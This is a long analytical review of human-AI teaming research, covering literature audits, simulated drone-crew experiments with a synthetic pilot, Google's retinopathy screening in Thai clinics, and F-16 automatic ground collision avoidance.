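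Shi and colleagues chose the 86 papers deliberately rather than at random. They looked for varied arrangements and for places where reviewers were likely to make mistakes, and they added papers to categories that had too few. The audit shows that such errors can be large, but it doesn't establish that half of all apparent core studies in the field are misfits, or that exactly a third of apparent workplace studies would still qualify after a full reading. Measuring how common these errors are would require a representative sample.

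Shi and colleagues also found that only 20 of the 86 papers made clear who could see the AI's output. Another 45 said the AI was visible without saying to whom. If a hospital AI shows its recommendation to one doctor, only that doctor can act on it or catch an error. If a nurse and a second doctor also see it, they can object, but the same mistake may influence all three. A reader who does not know who saw the recommendation cannot tell how to apply the result to a real ward.

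Two of the audit's other codes come closest to what is needed to count realistic studies. The first records the stakes, with categories for low-stakes laboratory work, graded or instructional work, workplaces, clinical or professional work, safety-critical work, the governance of platforms or institutions, and papers that leave the stakes unclear. Coders had to judge the consequences present in the study itself and ignore speculative uses. Kargarnovin and colleagues' rule has the opposite effect because it assigns the domain by intended use. Under the stakes code, a drone game with no consequences for the players would count as low-stakes laboratory work.

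The second code, temporal stability, records whether the relationship between the people was one-shot, short-term, repeated or part of an organisation. Shi and colleagues ask authors to report at least how long the relationship lasted or how often it recurred, because a single meeting cannot support claims about learning or routines and provides little evidence about how members learn who is expert in what. This code improves on the terms "long term" and "ad hoc" because it refers to the relationship in the study.

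The published findings include no totals for either code, so readers cannot tell how many of the 86 studies had real consequences or lasted beyond one session. Any totals for stakes would also need cautious interpretation, because the coders often disagreed. Two coders who independently judged the same 16 papers agreed on the stakes in about 10, and another pair agreed on 6 of 15. Shi and colleagues settled the disagreements afterwards, but their frequency suggests that many papers describe the consequences for participants too vaguely for trained readers to classify.

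Language models may not be a reliable substitute for reading the full papers. Shi and colleagues gave two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, information from outside the full texts, such as titles and whatever abstracts they could retrieve, in four separate runs. All four runs agreed on the arrangement in 59 papers, but 20 of those labels (34%) differed from the result of the full reading. The models were worse at recognising teams of several people than pairs of one person and an AI. The test was hard because abstracts were available for only 40 of the papers, and no run was repeated. Still, it shows that models can agree on a label because they share incomplete information.

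### How far the gap has narrowed

The reviews draw on some of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Three of them include the experiment with a simulated intensive-care team. Kargarnovin and colleagues classify it as healthcare, Hughes and Habli as a simulation, and Shi and colleagues as evidence about several people coordinating around an AI. All three descriptions are correct. The participants were doctors and nurses, which is a real advance on using students, but no patient was at risk.

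Since the review by O'Neill and colleagues, researchers have tested newer agents, done more work on changes in trust, and run many more studies about medicine, defence and emergencies. No reviewer has shown that a larger share of the experiments now takes place in real work, or that the experiments last longer. The share may have grown unnoticed, particularly because doctors who test an AI in their clinic may never call it a "team", in which case their studies would not appear in these searches. Neither Hughes and Habli nor Kargarnovin and colleagues searched beyond August 2025, so they also missed any later field studies.

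| Review | Sample and search terms | What the reviewers coded | Evidence on setting and duration | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and Habli | 54 studies in 53 papers, to April 2025; "human-AI team" and variants in the title or keywords | Environment, domain, team size, tasks and team structure | Mostly simulations and games; about four studies of students' own work; "long term" refers to the imagined team | How long experiments ran; work published under "human-autonomy" or "human-agent" teaming |
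| Kargarnovin and colleagues | 104 studies, 2015 to August 2025; "human-AI teaming", "human-AI collaboration" and variations | Application domain and aspect of teaming | Almost a third in high-stakes domains; an unstated number of field studies | Share of studies in real settings; length of studies; quality of each study |
| Chung and colleagues | 25 testbeds in 68 empirical studies of human-agent teaming | Nine features of the team, including life span | Simulated tasks, because the review covers testbeds | How common field studies are |
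| Wang and colleagues | Empirical studies of human-agent teaming | Four phases of team development | Research often isolates one phase | How long teams worked together |
| Shi and colleagues | 86 full texts chosen from 419 records; terms for teaming and for collaboration with AI | Human arrangement, authority, visibility, stakes and temporal stability | Suitable codes for real consequences and repeated contact, but no published totals | Rates for the whole field, because the sample was purposive |

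## A laboratory case: a synthetic pilot in a simulated drone crew

Nathan McNeese, who co-wrote the 2022 review, also worked on a series of experiments at Arizona State University in which a computer program piloted a simulated drone in a three-member crew. In the main experiment, two people worked with an agent that really ran on a computer, and nobody on the crew could do the job alone. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compares three kinds of crew. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), a final report to the US Office of Naval Research, describes what appears to be the same experiment in much more detail.

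### One mission

The crew has 40 minutes to photograph as many ground targets as it can. An ordinary mission has 11 or 12 targets, inside restricted zones that the drone must enter and leave at set points. The members communicate only by typed messages, and each knows something the others need. The navigator has the route, including the name and type of each waypoint and any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot controls the drone's heading, speed and altitude. The photographer controls the camera and knows what a good picture requires.

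Suppose the next target is called H-area. The navigator tells the pilot its name, the limits that apply there, and the radius within which the crew can photograph it. While the pilot flies towards it, the photographer asks for an altitude above 3,000 feet, and the two agree on an altitude and speed that suit the camera and stay within the navigator's limits. Once the drone is inside the radius, the photographer takes the picture, compares it with examples of good pictures, and tells the other two whether they can move on. Cooke and colleagues call this sequence information, negotiation and feedback. If the photographer's request comes late, the drone may reach the target at the wrong altitude and have to stay near the target or return to it.

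A crew starts each mission with 1,000 points. It loses points for time spent with a warning or alarm showing, for missed targets, and, most heavily, for taking good photographs too slowly. The researchers also score how efficiently the crew deals with each target. This score starts at 1,000 and drops by one point for every second inside the target's radius and by 200 for a bad or missed photograph. After 60 seconds, a good photograph therefore earns 940 points and a bad one earns 740.

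### How the synthetic pilot worked

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the pilot in ACT-R, a framework for writing programs that imitate human thinking. An ACT-R program has separate modules for functions such as vision, memory and movement, and a central set of if-then rules that selects the next step. The synthetic pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. One component interpreted messages, another decided what to write and when, and a third flew the drone. A fourth kept a record of the current situation for the other three.

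Language was the hardest part. The laboratory had moved its crews from headsets to typed messages partly because the program could handle text better than speech. In a preliminary experiment with 20 all-human crews, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message. Crews that typed coordinated differently from crews that talked, but their performance scores did not differ significantly.

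Even with text, the researchers had to give participants templates for writing to the pilot. They asked navigators to put everything about a waypoint into one message of short, complete sentences, and warned them that the pilot would probably not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area". Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that they could have spent more time improving the program's comprehension, but they wanted to study the deeper problems of teamwork. That was a sensible choice for an experiment, but it meant that participants had adapted to the agent before their first mission, whereas a crew in a hurry at work would probably abbreviate.

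Before the experiment, the synthetic pilot flew 120 test runs with simple software agents in the other two seats. It averaged 889 points on the pilot's individual score, well above the roughly 765 that inexperienced human pilots later achieved. With people in those seats, it averaged 608. Technical faults may explain part of the drop, but the test runs with predictable software partners were a poor guide to how the pilot would do with people.

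### Three kinds of pilot

Thirty crews took part in the main experiment, ten with each kind of pilot. In the first group, the program flew the drone. In the second, the pilot was a participant as inexperienced as the other two crew members. In the third, a trained experimenter acted as an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. Participants filled the other two seats in all three groups. The 70 participants were students at Arizona State University, 60 men and 10 women, with an average age just under 24. Each crew flew five missions in one seven-hour session.

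| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Experimenters' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the crews with a synthetic pilot performed as well as the novice crews. Their mission scores were slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). This does not show that the two kinds of crew performed equally well. With ten crews in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The standard was also low, because the human crews were students who had learned the task that day.

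The synthetic pilot did significantly worse on the other two scores. It flew less well than a novice, and its crews dealt with each target less efficiently. In four of its 50 missions it also stopped interacting with its crewmates, even when they wrote to it clearly and on time. The researchers treated the team scores for those missions as missing and used multiple imputation, which fills gaps with plausible values estimated from the rest of the data. This is defensible if the aim is to learn how people work with a functioning agent. An organisation deciding whether to use the agent would want the failed missions counted, because a pilot that goes silent on about one flight in 12 is dangerous even if it performs well on the rest.

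Crews with an expert pilot did best on every measure in the table, although their navigators and photographers were as inexperienced as everyone else's. Their odds of overcoming what the researchers call a roadblock, such as a new target that appears during the mission, were about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the crews with a synthetic pilot. Cooke and colleagues credit the expert's well-timed messages and suggest that a program able to send such messages could train human crews. The explanation is plausible, but the expert also flew better, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two advantages. A fourth group, with a skilled pilot who did not follow the script, could have separated them.

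### Coordination and change during the session

The laboratory measures coordination by the timing of the three messages about each target. If I, N and F are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback, the coordination score is:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

Suppose the navigator sends the information at 0 seconds, the pilot and photographer negotiate at 60, and the feedback comes at 90. κ is the time from information to feedback divided by the time from negotiation to feedback, so it is 90/30, or 3. If the pilot and photographer instead negotiate at 0 seconds and the navigator sends the information at 30, with feedback still at 90, κ is 60/90, or about 0.67. A score below 1 means that the crew did things in the wrong order. But a higher score is not always better, and Cooke and colleagues caution that the difference in scores between crews that typed and crews that talked does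 not mean that either coordinated better.

The researchers later analysed how regular the messages were. They recorded whether each member had written anything in each minute, then calculated what share of the repetition in this record belonged to longer repeated sequences. The share was 52 per cent in an example crew with the synthetic pilot, 47 per cent in one with the expert and 34 per cent in one with the novice. They describe the crews with a synthetic pilot as rigid and the novice crews as unstable, and suggest that the expert's crews did well because they were in between. This may be right, but some of the rigidity consisted of periods when nobody wrote anything, and the expert's skill alone could also explain those crews' success.

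The crews' messages are easier to interpret. Cooke and colleagues report that crews with a synthetic pilot relied more on asking for information ("pulling") than on volunteering it ("pushing"). Their counts only partly support this. These crews did send fewer status updates and repeat more requests, but in the first mission they asked about each other's status 5.5 times on average, compared with 14.2 for novice crews. The crews differed more clearly in how they changed over time. By the fifth mission, novice crews had nearly halved their questions, to 7.4, presumably because members had learned what the others would need, while crews with a synthetic pilot still asked 5.8.

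Between the first and fourth missions, the novice pilots' individual scores improved, the experts' stayed about the same, and the synthetic pilot's got worse. The synthetic pilot's scores may have fallen because participants strayed from the message templates as they gained confidence, although nobody tested this. The mission scores are weaker evidence of a decline. Crews with a synthetic pilot scored lower on the fifth mission than on the first, but the fifth was deliberately harder, with 20 targets, and the overall test for different trends among the three groups was not significant.

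### Hidden pilots, planned failures and a second session

Much of the later work replaced the program with a hidden person. Cooke argues that this Wizard of Oz method lets researchers develop the agent around the team's needs, but it works only if participants believe they are working with a machine. In an earlier experiment, she and her colleagues told half of 20 crews that their pilot was a program and the other half that the pilot was a person in another location. Every pilot was a human participant. The two groups had almost identical mission scores, 256 and 259, but those who thought the pilot was a program rated it more highly and were keener to work with it again.

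Of the participants told that the pilot was a program, 90 per cent said afterwards, when asked, that they had at some point suspected it was human. Cooke and colleagues think the question itself may have revealed the deception. Even so, the answers are a reason for caution in any experiment that depends on it.

The Arizona State researchers then ran a longer experiment, with ten 40-minute missions in two sessions one or two weeks apart. A trained experimenter in a separate room played the pilot and imitated how the synthetic pilot had communicated. From the second mission on, the researchers introduced failures at chosen targets. Some were in the automation, such as a display that showed the wrong waypoint, and others were in the agent. In the tenth mission, the busiest, they added a simulated cyber-attack.

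Crews improved on most measures over the ten missions. Their scores rose, and they volunteered more information and asked for less. They also overcame more of the automation failures, but fewer of the agent's failures. One session might well have been too short to reveal these opposite trends, and mission scores alone would not have shown that crews were getting worse at overcoming the agent's failures. In the laboratory's earlier experiments, mission scores had consistently levelled off after four missions, so researchers could easily have decided that four were enough.

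The cause of the second trend is uncertain. Crews may have come to rely on the pilot and stopped checking it, which would be automation bias, or the later agent failures may have been harder to notice. Every crew had the same kind of pilot, so there was no comparison group to test either explanation. Crews generally handled the cyber-attack badly, but it came only in the most difficult mission, so the workload may partly explain their performance.

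### How trust changed

In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) studied trust in a hidden human pilot in the same kind of simulation. Low-performing crews trusted the supposed agent less than medium and high performers did, and trust in it declined. The researchers did not vary trust, so distrust may have harmed performance, or poor results may have made people distrust the pilot. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021) examined whether trust is related to how far members anticipate what others need to know, a possible link between the two lines of research.

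A decline in trust is common but not inevitable. In their review *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) find that trust in AI teammates tends to fall because people overestimate them at first. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports the reverse in teams working on a different control task, some of which included a hidden person presented as an AI. Participants initially rated this supposed AI below a human in the same role, but by the third session the difference was negligible. Trust seems to depend on what people expect and on what the agent then does. If researchers deliberately make an agent fail, its teammates should trust it less, so a decline may show that their trust is becoming better calibrated.

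People can also trust some of an AI's abilities more than others. *The evolution of trust research in human-AI teams*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that people have more confidence in an AI's technical abilities than in its social ones, citing Wen Duan and colleagues' 2024 paper *Understanding the Evolvement of Trust Over Time within Human-AI Teams*, among others. A drone crew might therefore trust the synthetic pilot to hold an altitude but doubt that it will mention a problem unprompted. A single questionnaire score for trust would combine these two judgments.

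Trust also spreads between people. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI. According to the Poznań article, which draws on this study and one other, people trust an AI more when a teammate they respect endorses it, and scepticism spreads in the same way. Researchers cannot observe this in the most common kind of experiment, which pairs one person with one AI. Because teammates influence each other, trust measurements from a photographer and a navigator on the same crew are not independent.

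### What the drone experiments can and cannot show

The strength of these experiments is control. In the main one, the crews did the same task and the planned difference between them was the pilot, so the pilot probably caused the differences in how the other crew members worked. The researchers could also safely stage a rare event, such as a cyber-attack, at a chosen target.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about professionals. A trained drone crew has procedures for a pilot that stops answering, and its members may notice a wrong waypoint that a student would miss. They may also have habits that an agent disrupts, so results from students could either understate or overstate how well professionals would work with one. A newer Georgia Institute of Technology experiment on the same testbed had 42 participants in 21 crews, but their average age was only 20.5.

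Participants also worked without the pressures of an organisation. In the preliminary experiment on typing and talking, they earned $10 an hour, and each member of the best crew received a $100 bonus. The pay may have encouraged them to try hard, but it cannot reproduce the choice between reporting a fault and finishing a mission that a superior wants done.

Even the longest series, ten missions of 40 minutes, totalled only 6 hours and 40 minutes, less than a normal working day. The gap of a week or two between sessions lets researchers see whether a crew retains what it has learned, but it is too short to reveal deskilling or risky workarounds. These limits matter more when others use the research in different settings. Cooke's laboratory developed the theory that a team's thinking consists largely of its members' interactions. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* applies this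 theory to crews who control ships from shore and calls for long-term studies in real operations to check such ideas.

### Agents built on language models

The synthetic pilot predates modern language models, so its results are not a sound basis for predicting how a crew that included such a model would perform. A current model would probably interpret "haere" and an abbreviated list of speed limits correctly, so the templates might be unnecessary. It might also respond to an unclear message with a sensible question instead of falling silent. It is less certain that it would tell the photographer about a problem before being asked, because that requires tracking what each crewmate already knows.

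Repeating the main experiment with a language model as a fourth kind of pilot would help separate these abilities. If the crew still dealt with targets less efficiently than novices did, poor comprehension of English could no longer be the main explanation.

Researchers have tested language models as teammates in simpler tasks, such as the word and cooking games described earlier. Hughes and Habli also list two experiments with a very similar drone-crew task in which the AI is the navigator, who plans the route, passes on waypoint information and confirms photographs. This role may be a better test of teamwork than the pilot's, because the navigator has to send the first message about every target without being asked.

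*Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024) proposes using "human digital twins", software models that stand in for human team members, to study how trust develops. Researchers could use them to simulate thousands of missions cheaply and help decide which failures to stage for a real crew. But the synthetic pilot scored 889 with software partners and 608 with people, so researchers would still need to check the results with human crews.

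## A clinic case: eye screening in Thailand

Nurses in Thai clinics have used a deep-learning system from Google to screen patients for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. It can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. These were real patients, whereas the drone crews in Arizona did a simulated task in which their mistakes harmed nobody.

The nurse and the system depend on each other, and most of the trouble in the clinics came from that dependence. The system can't grade an eye until the nurse has taken a usable photograph, and the nurse can't act on a grade until the system has produced one. Hughes and Habli might well call such a system a tool despite this dependence, since it only classifies images.

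Thailand needed help with eye screening. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an April 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, the country had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and the health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of the patients every year. If the specialists had to read all the photographs themselves, each would have 13,500 patients a year.

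### The accuracy that justified deployment

Google's researchers published their first large test in 2016. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the model achieved an area under the curve of 0.991 for retinopathy serious enough to refer. This means that, given one randomly chosen image with the disease and one without, the model would score the diseased image higher 99.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

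*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) later compared the algorithm with human graders on 25,326 gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme. This was a good check that the model worked on the population it was meant for, but because every image was gradable, the test could not show how often a nurse in a busy clinic would take a photograph that the system could not use.

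According to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, the system received in 2018 a CE mark, which allows a medical device to be sold in Europe. The mark also covered Thailand. Regulators focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require evidence that patients would be better off. The case for deployment was strong on accuracy, which Google put above 90 per cent and called "human specialist level". The system could also, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes, while patients waited up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading.

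### How nurses screened patients

Before the system arrived, a nurse photographed the back of each patient's eye, looked at the image and sent it to an ophthalmologist or retinal specialist, who usually worked elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye had retinopathy but not how severe it was. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said.

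Under the old process, nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and received results one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message instead and usually had a recommendation within days, occasionally within hours. The process was slow, but the patients who seemed to need answers most could get them faster through this informal route, and no one had to wait at the clinic for results.

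With the system, the nurse took the same kind of photograph and uploaded it to a remote server, which returned a grade during the visit. If the grade showed disease, the nurse could refer the patient to an ophthalmologist at once. The system returned no grade if the photograph fell below its quality threshold, and under the study's original rules that patient also had to see an ophthalmologist.

Nurses hoped to get better at reading photographs by comparing their readings with the system's. They also wanted support in arguments with doctors, who sometimes dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. Researchers in mammography and colonoscopy have looked more closely at whether clinicians' skills grow or fade over months of using such systems.

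### What happened in the clinics

Beede and her colleagues regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the work. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that a study of the system's accuracy ran alongside the visits, and that its patients had agreed to close observation and medical supervision. The accuracy study was therefore a supervised trial rather than routine deployment.

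Observation and interviews are good for finding out how a problem arises, especially one that nobody thought to measure. They are much weaker for estimating how common the problem is or how much harm it does, and the study had no comparison group of clinics without the system. Google was studying its own product, so the unfavourable findings are more credible than favourable ones would have been.

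The most visible problem was that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images too blurred or dark to grade reliably. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Retinal Physician puts the rejection rate in Thailand at 8 to 39 per cent, a range that presumably reflects differences between clinics.

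If developers raise such a threshold, the system makes fewer mistakes on the images it grades but leaves more patients without a grade. A test that uses only gradable images measures the first effect but not the second. In the clinics, rejected images burdened both patients and nurses, who sometimes spent time retaking or editing a photograph. Nurses found this particularly frustrating when the rejected photograph looked healthy to them. Better lighting would probably have reduced the number of rejections without any change to the classifier.

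Slow internet connections caused the next problem. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m., and the clinic screened only ten of them in the first two hours, although nurses could photograph dozens an hour. Under the old process, a slow connection hardly mattered, because an email that took all night to send would still arrive weeks before anyone needed the answer. Once patients were waiting for the grade, every upload delay lengthened the queue. A faster classifier would not have helped, because the images were slow to reach it.

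The third difficulty was referral. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Withholding a grade from an unclear image was arguably right, but the rule requiring a referral whenever a grade was missing caused unnecessary trips.

The researchers changed that rule during the study. Instead of referring these patients automatically, they had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records and decide who needed an examination. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The change did not alter the model, but it used some of the specialist time that the system was supposed to save, and these patients presumably had to wait for an answer again.

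The system also let nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the new tool. She added that patients did not much mind whether a person or a machine read their images. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) therefore goes too far in stating that the system "proved unusable" in Thai clinics. It worked for most photographs but could not be relied on to give every patient a same-day result.

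### Good accuracy in the same setting

In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, who had also worked on the field study with Beede, published the accuracy results with a different group of colleagues. Their study is very probably the one that ran alongside the clinic visits. It was prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the comparison before collecting the patients' results. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports 7,651 eligible patients across nine primary care sites in the national screening programme.

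The system graded photographs during the visit, and local retina specialists also read them. A panel of three US retina specialists then decided the correct grade for each patient. The main outcome was vision-threatening retinopathy, which includes the severe forms of the disease and swelling at the centre of the retina. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that a reader catches, and specificity is the share of patients without it that the reader correctly clears.

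| | Deep-learning system | Local retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7) |

Of every 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, the system would miss about nine and the specialists about 15. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01), though part of it could arise if Thai and American specialists distinguish moderate from severe disease slightly differently. Specificity was practically identical. The system kept most of its laboratory accuracy in real clinics.

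This does not contradict what the nurses described, because accuracy measures whether a grade is correct, not how many patients get no grade, how long the others wait for one, or what happens to them afterwards. Yuan and Lee (2022) note in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* that Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues themselves discussed slow internet connections and problems with cameras and their operators.

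An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have vision-threatening disease, and the system rejects the photographs of 200. Assume the disease is as common among those 200 as among the rest, the clinic refers all 200, and the system has the sensitivity and specificity in the table for the other 800.

| Result | With disease | Without disease | Total |
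|---|---|---|---|
| No grade, referred | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Graded as diseased, referred | 73 | 33 | 106 |
| Graded as clear, sent home | 7 | 687 | 694 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The clinic refers 213 people who do not have the disease, and 180 of them travel only because of a rejected photograph. Even a classifier that made no mistakes on gradable images could prevent at most the other 33 journeys. Reviewing rejected images before referring patients, as the researchers began to do, could prevent many of the 180, although some of those journeys might be useful because other eye diseases can also spoil a photograph.

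Yuan and Lee also doubt whether the accuracy study justified using the system on a large scale. The specialists who checked its grades were more highly trained than the national programme's usual graders, so specificity might be lower in ordinary use. They call better attendance at referral appointments and more efficient use of staff "implied but unproven". And a correct referral does little good if the patient can't get treatment. These objections are fair. The study was designed to measure accuracy, and it had no separate group of patients screened in the old way whose later health could be compared.

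### Developing a system with its users

Beede and colleagues recommend studying clinicians' work both before and alongside any test of accuracy. The National Academies contrast the Thai case with a 2021 study by Singer and colleagues, which examined machine-learning tools that had successfully supported clinical decisions. The developers of those tools were much more involved in the places where clinicians would use them, and repeated exchanges with users shaped the final systems.

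This could have helped in Thailand. A developer who had spent a morning in one of the slower clinics before designing the process would probably have asked what should happen when an upload took ten minutes. But as the National Academies describe it, Singer and colleagues looked at successful tools. If developers of failed tools consulted their users just as often, consultation can't explain the successes, so a comparison with failures is needed. Thailand also differs less from the successful cases than it seems, because Google did work with nurses there and changed the referral rule as a result, although it learned about some of the problems only once patients were already in the queue.

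### What followed

The best later evidence about Google's system comes from India, where it had screened 600,000 people by the time Brant, Yin and colleagues reported on it in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025). They checked a random sample of patients screened at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. US ophthalmologists graded the photographs of 4,537 patients, and the researchers compared those grades with the system's.

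For the two most serious stages of retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0 per cent and specificity 96.4 per cent. The system gave a few of these patients too mild a grade but still marked all 146 for referral. With so few patients, the true rate of missed referrals could still be as high as about 2 per cent. The figures also cover only the 3,941 patients with gradable photographs and exclude the other 13 per cent of the sample. That share is lower than the rejection rate in Thailand, but the comparison is rough because the Thai figure counts images that the system rejected in the clinic. The results are strong evidence of accuracy in routine use, but they do not cover queues, journeys or treatment.

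Other developers also cannot assume that their classifiers will do as well. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven algorithms on photographs of US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 per cent. In a 2025 evaluation of eight systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in London, sensitivity for the most dangerous disease was much higher, between 95.8 and 99.5 per cent. But the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3 and 61.4 per cent of people without retinopathy. The system with the most false positives would give a hospital's human graders far more work than the one with the fewest.

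Researchers have also begun to test one of the benefits that Yuan and Lee considered unproven. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* summarises a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5 per cent of referred patients attended their appointment if they received an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6 per cent of those who waited for a human grader. Immediate results therefore seem to help, though almost half of the referred patients who received them still did not see a specialist.

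In Thailand, Google has described plans for a local company, Perceptra, to work with the health ministry on using the model in public hospitals. Rajavithi Hospital's *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand* is a registered study of 34,500 patients in 13 health districts, with Ruamviboonsuk as one of its contacts. It would compare screening by AI with screening by health workers on efficiency, effectiveness, and patient and staff satisfaction. The registry lists it as not yet enrolling. The study is observational, so if the hospitals that use AI also have better cameras or faster connections, the researchers will have to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the AI.

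## An aviation case: collision avoidance and AI pilots in fighter aircraft

A mistake by an agent that controls a fighter aircraft can kill the pilot within seconds, whereas the eye-screening system in Thailand usually caused only a wasted journey when it could not grade a photograph. Collecting evidence in flight is therefore slower and far more expensive. The US Air Force has done it in two ways. Since 2014, ordinary F-16 squadrons have flown with a safety system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Test crews have also flown in a heavily modified F-16 controlled by AI programs that can fight another aircraft at close range, with safety pilots who can take over.

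### When the system takes control

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, is designed to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Pilots may do this when they faint in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or are concentrating on a target. According to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which also built the synthetic drone pilot.

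The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain, accounting for how the aircraft can manoeuvre. If it predicts an imminent collision, at the last instant it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

A simplified example shows why the trigger cannot be a fixed height. If an aircraft dives at an angle γ and speed v, and an acceleration a bends its path upwards, the height it loses in the pull-up is:

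h = (v²/a)(1 − cos γ)

Suppose the aircraft is flying at 200 metres per second, takes one second to roll level, and then pulls up with a net acceleration of about 4 g, because gravity cancels part of the 5 g. In a 30-degree dive, it loses 100 metres during the roll and about 140 in the pull-up, so the recovery must start at least 240 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive, it must start at about 680 metres. A system that always acted at 680 metres would constantly interrupt low flying, but one that always acted at 240 would be too late in the steeper dive.

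Pilots call it a nuisance activation when the system takes over although they have the situation under control. Acting earlier would leave more margin for error but cause more nuisance activations, and a sudden 5 g pull is dangerous if another aircraft is close by. The designers therefore required the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, as Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), a study of test pilots' views, links their trust to this limit on activation, to a recovery manoeuvre that suited their preferences, and to training.

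According to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022), the system prompts the pilot to act, takes control if the pilot does not respond, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. Pilots can also override it. In the best-known case, a student with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the diving aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student then regained consciousness and pulled up harder.

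### Three years of surveys and interviews

Engineers had been developing the system since at least 1983. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) records "fierce resistance" from pilots, despite the system's potential to save their lives. Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, began studying the reasons for this resistance before squadrons received the system. From 2012 to 2014, he and his team questioned test pilots, engineers, managers and operational pilots. Niedober (2014) reports the part of that work concerning engineers, including how organisation and culture affected trust.

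AFRL then started a field study with serving pilots. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a four-year plan that began with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) gives results for three yearly rounds between 2015 and 2018. Joseph Lyons also helped write the definition of a human-machine team discussed at the start.

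| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with it switched off, and others turned it off for formation flights. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, analysed that year's interviews using grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories from what people tell them rather than test a hypothesis chosen in advance. They judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism. Pilots often blamed hardware for its faults, which let them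 keep trusting its logic. To the researchers' surprise, pilots reported that activations had not damaged the system's reputation.

For this longitudinal study, researchers returned to the same community every year, but not all the participants were the same. Lyons puts the whole sample at about 500 F-16 pilots. The first round included at most 310, and fewer if anyone took part in both the survey and an interview, so at least about 190 must have joined later. Some of the rise in trust may therefore come from turnover, as new pilots who had trained with the system replaced older sceptics. The number of survey responses also fell by almost half, and pilots who had lost interest in the subject may have been less likely to reply.

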